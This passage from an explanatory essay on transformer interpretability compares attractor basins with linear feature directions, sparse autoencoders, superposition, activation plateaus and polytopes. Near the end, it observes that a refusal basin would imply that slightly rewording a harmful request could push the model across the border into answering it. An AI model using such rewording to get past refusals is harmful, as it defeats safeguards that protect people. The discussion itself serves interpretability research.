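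Text generation involves another kind of repetition, because the model runs again for every new token. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) copied activations between runs that gave correct answers and runs that gave false ones. Corrupting a single step spoiled a correct run in 87.5% of cases. At layer 20, repairs succeeded at most 29.2% of the time, compared with a baseline of 10.4%. The paper infers that false answers have a wide, deep basin. But there are usually far more wrong answers than correct ones, so damage could be easier than repair even without a basin. The text already written also becomes part of the input, which can make a model persist in its mistake even if its activations never settle.

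The test is simpler when a model applies the same map repeatedly. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad show that the training gradient of their Attractor Models generally grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches 1. This gives the models some protection, which ordinary language models lack, against losing their fixed points.

*A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) carried out much of the test on a text generator that feeds its previous estimate of the text into the next denoising step. The researchers froze a pooled version of this loop and ran it until the relative change per update fell from 11.6% to about 0.009%. They also disturbed the feedback and found that one contracting direction came to dominate as the model began repeating itself. However, the model's actual drift late in denoising was only weakly aligned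 with that direction (average cosine 0.15), so the fixed point explains only part of the motion. The attractor here is repetitive text, which is a failure of the generator rather than a category it has learned.

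## Basins and feature directions as units for interpreting transformers

Most researchers who interpret language models look for directions, not basins. They assume that each property of a text, such as being in French or mentioning a city, corresponds to one direction in activation space, and that the activation's distance along that direction measures how strongly the property is present. The two approaches divide the same model into different parts and lead to different predictions about the effects of changing its activations.

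### More directions than neurons

Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reduces it to two rules: the vectors for different properties add up when the properties occur together, and a vector gets longer when its property gets stronger. An activation x is then roughly

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is its strength and b is a constant. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts work this way, from a strong version, in which all of them do. They cite evidence that the strong version is false for some models.

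A feature direction rarely lines up with a single neuron, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. A linear network kept only as many features as it had dimensions. A network with a ReLU at the output kept more, provided each feature was usually absent.

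A small example shows why rarity matters. Suppose five directions of length 1 lie 72 degrees apart in a plane, and the network reads each feature by measuring the state along its direction, subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero. If only feature 1 is present, its readout is 0.69, and the subtraction removes the false 0.31 that each of its two neighbours would otherwise show. If features 1 and 3 are present together, both readouts fall to zero, and feature 2, which is absent, shows 0.31.

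Sparse autoencoders try to recover feature directions from a model's recorded activations. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activation. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features. Unlike the autoencoders that stored photographs, a sparse autoencoder is a tool for studying another network and is not run repeatedly on its own output.

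| | Feature directions | Basins |
|---|---|---|
| What they identify | A property and its strength | A region of states with the same outcome |
| How researchers find them | Train a sparse autoencoder, or fit a direction to labelled examples | Disturb states and follow them through later layers |
| What a push should do | Change the property in proportion to the push | Little until the state crosses a border, then a sudden change |
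| How properties combine | Their vectors add up | Each combination has its own basin |

### Ten properties, 1,024 basins

The last row shows what looks like a serious problem for basins. Ten yes-or-no properties need ten directions, but they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and twenty properties have more than a million. If a network had to learn a separate basin for each combination, it could not handle a sentence with many independent properties.

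A defender of basins can reply that the energy may be a sum of independent parts. Give each property a double well from the first section:

$$E(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(\frac{x_i^4}{4} - \frac{x_i^2}{2}\right)$$

Each coordinate settles independently at +1 or −1, so the landscape has 1,024 minima, although ten terms are enough to describe it. Changing one property means crossing a single ridge of height 1/4 and leaves the other nine coordinates unchanged.

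The reply works, but it relies on directions again, because each term depends on the state's position along one direction. The basin theory then claims only that each direction has two resting values with a threshold between them. The 1,024 basins are just the possible combinations of resting values along ten separate directions, and none of them is a more natural category than the rest.

Categories such as "bird" need the properties to depend on one another. Suppose x₁ stands for having feathers and x₂ for flying, and add the term −c x₁x₂, which lowers the energy when the two properties agree. At c = 0.2, all four combinations are still stable, but the two that agree each have an energy of −0.72, while the two that conflict each have an energy of −0.32. Above c = 0.5, the conflicting combinations are no longer minima. A state that represents a penguin would then drift to "feathers and flight"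 or to "neither" after the slightest push.

Basins are therefore most useful when properties stabilize one another, a relationship that a plain list of directions leaves out. Sharkey and colleagues make the related criticism that sparse autoencoders treat an activation as a "bag of features" and don't explain why the features are arranged as they are.

### What a push should do

Adding a steering vector to a model's activations should have a gradual effect along a feature direction but a sudden one at the border of a basin. In the double well, for example, a state at −1 returns to −1 after any push smaller than 1, but settles at +1 after a push of 1.1 toward +1.

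A sudden change in the output is weak evidence for a border, though. Suppose a model is choosing between two words, and a push steadily raises the score of the second relative to the first, from −6 to +6. The second word's probability rises from 0.2% to only 5% in the first quarter of the push, then reaches 95% by the three-quarter point. The softmax, which converts scores to probabilities, creates this jump. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found similar step-shaped curves even when they changed the activations just before the output, where no layers remain to create a plateau. They therefore relied on distances between activations.

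Splitting the push in two would be a sharper test of whether a property is a basin or a direction. In the double well, a push of 1.2 from −1 moves the state to 0.2, and it then settles at +1. Two pushes of 0.6 have no lasting effect if the state has time to settle between them. If the property is a direction that later layers preserve, the two smaller pushes should produce the same total change as the single large one. The test is harder in a transformer because the same vector can have different effects at different layers.

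According to Giglemiani and colleagues, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that removing an active feature changed a model's behaviour much more than doubling it did, and that weakening the feature had nearly as much effect as removing it. This asymmetry fits the idea of thresholds, since doubling a feature should do little if "on" is a resting value. But *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that subtracting any part of the original activation tends to be unusually disruptive, and suggests that this is related to Lindsey's result.

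### How error correction could create plateaus

A network that computes with features in superposition may need thresholds. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a network that must determine, for every pair of yes-or-no features, whether both are present. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. Their design uses fewer by having each neuron apply a threshold to check whether at least two features from a random subset are present. The output for a given pair is the average of all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. When few features are present at once, the number of neurons needed grows only as m^(2/3) for m features, apart from logarithmic factors.

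The averages are slightly wrong because other features also activate some of the neurons. Hänni and colleagues require every readout to be within a small error ε of the true 0 or 1. They chose this over the weaker requirement that some boundary separate the 0s from the 1s, because later layers may be unable to compute with features that are only barely separate. Small errors can build up in a deep network, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct the errors. With these layers, a network of width d can imitate a yes-or-no circuit of width about d^1.5, or a million for d = 10,000, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

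Two ReLU units are enough to correct a single readout z:

$$g(z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(z - \tfrac14\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(z - \tfrac34\right)$$

This function turns anything below ¼ into 0 and anything above ¾ into 1. If it acts repeatedly, 0.45 becomes 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and then 0, while 0.55 becomes 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1. The feature still has a direction, but its strength has two attractors, with a boundary at ½. Ten such features together have 1,024 basins, so basins and feature directions can both describe the same network.

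Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) argued that this kind of correction could explain activation plateaus. A random push changes thousands of features slightly, so the correction removes it, while a push along one feature crosses that feature's threshold at a much shorter length. If GPT-2's smallest version had 20,000 features in random directions in its 768 dimensions, a random push would have to be about seven times as long as a push along one feature to carry any absent feature past the threshold of ½.

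If ten features are present at strength 1, the interference at each readout is typically √(10/768), or 0.11, and a threshold of ½ almost never gives a wrong answer. Heimersheim and Mendel suppose that about 100 are present. The interference is then 0.36, and about 8% of the 20,000 readouts would be wrong. Simple thresholds would therefore fail in GPT-2 unless its directions interfere less than random ones or its features have very unequal strengths.

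Some evidence also suggests that any thresholds are far from independent. If each feature had its own independent threshold, a push along two features at once would have no effect until it crossed one of the two thresholds. The border in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiments would then be a square, which corresponds to an infinite exponent p. They measured p = 2.42, much closer to the value for a circle, which is 2.

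### Strength and thresholds

Full correction also conflicts with Olah's second rule, that a longer vector means a stronger property. A stage that turns every strength into 0 or 1 removes the difference between "slightly rude" and "very rude". The theory of superposed computation mostly avoids this problem by studying yes-or-no features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, acknowledges that its results don't fully capture continuous values. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Adler and Shavit's construction applies thresholds after every stage, which gives it a capacity nearly proportional to the square of the width, higher than that of Hänni and colleagues' construction.

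A compromise is to correct only the low readings. In the five-feature example, subtracting 0.31 removes faint false readings but still lets a stronger feature give a larger readout. Absence then behaves like an attractor, while a feature that is present can have a range of strengths. Pushing the activation toward a feature would have no effect until the push crossed the threshold, after which the effect would grow with the push. Steering experiments that use only a few push sizes would easily miss this pattern.

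### Sensitive directions and autoencoder errors

Heimersheim and Mendel used GPT-2 to test the prediction that real activations should sit on plateaus and random points should not. They rotated an early activation and measured the change in the next-word probabilities. When the starting point was a real activation, the probabilities hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, but when it was a random point with the same overall statistics, they changed immediately. Heimersheim and Mendel caution that this result may only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unnatural inputs.

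The second prediction was that pushes towards another real activation should have an effect sooner than pushes towards a random point, because they concentrate the change in fewer features. The first results supported this, but Lee and Heimersheim later found a flaw. A vector from the current activation to another one also subtracts the current activation, and this subtraction has a large effect of its own. When they used the difference between two other activations instead, real and random activations gave almost the same results. Heimersheim now has less confidence in the second result.

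A similar correction changed the interpretation of a 2024 finding about sparse autoencoders. Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same size. The reconstructions altered the model's predictions two to four and a half times as much. This suggested that sparse autoencoders lose exactly the information the model uses, even when their reconstructions look accurate.

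Gurnee's random changes were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model is more sensitive to changes in those directions. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison over about 2 million tokens, using random changes that followed the natural pattern of variation. The gap mostly closed, though its size still varied by layer. The errors therefore no longer look unusually harmful for their size, but they are still large enough to matter.

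The reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders have structure. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders mostly have trouble reconstructing the same passages as smaller ones, so part of the error probably comes from the method rather than from too small a dictionary.

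Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along single autoencoder features. These always had more effect than directions chosen without regard to the natural variation in activations, but only some had more effect than directions that took this variation into account. Features had larger effects when they came from autoencoders that use fewer features per activation. Training the autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions did not make the effects larger, although one might expect such training to find the directions that matter most.

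### Activations assembled from features

If an activation is just a sum of features, we should be able to build a convincing one by adding features together. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this at an early layer of GPT-2 with three kinds of synthetic activation, each copying the feature strengths of a real one. The first used random features, the second used features about as rare as the originals, and the third also copied the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

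They then pushed 1,000 real activations towards each kind of target in 100 steps and recorded the step at which the model's final activations changed most sharply. Each score in the table is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these steps for the given kind of target and for real targets, so 0 means the distributions are identical. In the last column, every push covers the full distance to its target, however far that is.

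| Target of the push | Average step of sharpest change | Gap, steps of fixed length | Gap, steps relative to distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random point with matching statistics | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random features | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Features of matching rarity | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Matching rarity and angles | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a bag of features, because copying the angles brings synthetic activations much closer to it. The last column, which removes the effect of distance, weakens this conclusion. There, random features come closest to real activations, although the paper's text says they do worse than the other two kinds. Much of the third kind's advantage therefore comes from its targets being nearer to the starting points.

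A second experiment pushed the synthetic activations towards random points. Real activations had the flattest surroundings. Synthetic activations with matching angles had surroundings no flatter than those of random points, and those with only matching rarity had steeper surroundings. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors explained very little of the difference.

This second result bears on the combination argument because, if every feature had its own independent threshold, any combination of features, even an artificial one, would sit on a plateau. The missing plateaus suggest that only some combinations are stable, as in the penguin example with a large c. But the autoencoder's features may not be the ones the model uses, in which case their sums would have no plateau under either view. The experiment covered one layer of a small model and only the last token of each prompt.

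### Polytopes

A third way to divide up activation space starts from the neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that each ReLU neuron divides its input space with a flat boundary and is active on only one side. Together, these boundaries divide the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes, and the network is exactly linear within each polytope. The list of which neurons are active, called a spline code, identifies the polytope. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible codes, but if their input space is two-dimensional, at most 56 can occur, because ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 pieces.

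Polytopes are different from basins. The correction function g has three linear pieces, with boundaries at ¼ and ¾. Its two basins meet at ½, in the middle of a piece, so the basin of 0 includes one whole piece and half of another. Janiak and colleagues note that stable regions in language models seem to be much larger than polytopes, and that polytopes don't correspond to differences in meaning.

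The two may still be related. Shinkle and Heimersheim counted how many neurons switched on or off per unit of distance along a path between two prompts in GPT-2 Large. GPT-2's activation function is smooth, so "on" only means that a neuron's output is positive. In most layers, the count rose moderately at the edge of a plateau, and it didn't rise for a pair of prompts without plateaus. This suggests that many small boundaries, where individual neurons switch, together form the larger border of a plateau.

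### What people can recognise

Units for interpretation also have to make sense to people. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared single neurons with learned directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They found the directions by splitting a layer's activations into a few non-negative parts, a method related to sparse autoencoders. For each of 80 neurons per classifier, they used the images that activated the neuron most to pick a matching direction.

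In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, and then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers recruited 481 people, and 392 completed the study successfully.

| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, subjects matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
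| VGG16, subjects matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If all the activating images show fish and all the others show dogs, a participant can choose correctly without noticing any other pattern. In their second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore matched the subjects of the two groups of images, though they say this control was only partly successful. The directions influenced the classifiers' decisions about as much as the neurons did in ResNet50, and slightly more in VGG16. People also found directions easier to recognise in deeper layers, while the trend for neurons was weaker and not statistically reliable.

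The study supports distributed codes over localist ones, but it didn't include basins. Nobody has yet asked people whether the images in one basin of a trained classifier share something recognisable. Being recognisable isn't enough either, since the whole-digit memories in sharp dense networks were easy to read even though the classifier never had to settle. Directions also aren't equally readable in all models. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) found sparse-autoencoder features harder to interpret in vision models trained without labels than in models trained with labels.

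### The limits of a dictionary of directions

Sparse autoencoders have made directions practical to study, but they introduce errors. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A larger dictionary reduces the error, but in the extreme it would have one feature for each training example. It would then be a list of exemplars, much like the autoencoders that turned every photograph into an attractor.

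Feature boundaries also depend on the dictionary. A feature for cats may split into features for Siamese and Persian cats when the dictionary grows. A feature for words beginning with "e" may fail to respond to "elephant" because a separate elephant feature has absorbed that word. In both examples, the autoencoder lowers its sparsity penalty by using fewer features at once, whether or not the model itself makes the same division.

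Many features may be too rare to find. Olah writes in his notes for Anthropic that a dictionary of 13 million features included features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about individual coffee shops. He estimates that the total number of features is at least a hundred times larger.

These problems can exist even when accuracy scores are high. The usual score compares the copying error with the total variation in the activations, so an error of 1 gives 90% when the variation is 10 and 99% when it is 100. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, reports that this score can rise as models get larger while the copies preserve the model's behaviour less well. A Stanford commentary, *Methodological disaster zone*, cites the finding that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of detecting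 and steering concepts.

Other properties don't fit on a single line. Days of the week may lie on a circle, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Sharkey and colleagues say that later work has refuted the original assumption that every feature is one-dimensional. Olah's two rules still allow such curves, because each point on the circle has its own ray from the origin. Distance along the ray gives the strength, and turning from one ray to another changes the day. But an autoencoder can cover a circle with any number of directions, so the number of "day" features it finds is little evidence of how many the model has.

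Seven separate basins would fit the circle even less well, because they would pull midnight on Tuesday to one day or the other. A single ring-shaped attractor, like the one in the diffusion experiments, would leave it between the two days. The shape of the activations at one layer can't distinguish these accounts, because they differ in whether intermediate points stay intermediate through the later layers.

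For graded properties such as size, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) proposes using methods from psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to perception. These include measuring how finely a model distinguishes nearby values and testing whether changing its activations changes its answer. If the model distinguishes nearby values well along the whole scale, that would be evidence against a few broad basins. If it does so only near certain values, that would suggest borders between basins there.

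### What a list of basins would need

Basins would still add to what a dictionary of features provides, because a basin's border would show how much of a property is enough to change what the model does. A feature's strength shows only how much of the property is present. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them. If refusal also had a basin, its border would separate the harmful requests that the model refuses from those it answers, and slightly rewording a request just inside the border could lead the model to answer it.

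Basins are hard to use as units because their borders are hard to find. Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands or millions of candidate features at once, whereas no method lists the basins of a language model. Testing 50 mixtures for every pair among 1,000 categories would take about 25 million runs, and the result would depend on the prompts chosen to represent each category. These tests would also miss any basin nobody had thought to look for.

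Using features could make the search take less computation. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest checking whether the model doesn't respond to a feature below some strength. Testing 20,000 features at 50 strengths each would take a million runs per prompt and would show which directions have thresholds and which have a graded effect. If a feature's threshold changed when other features were present, that would be the first sign of the coupling that whole categories require.
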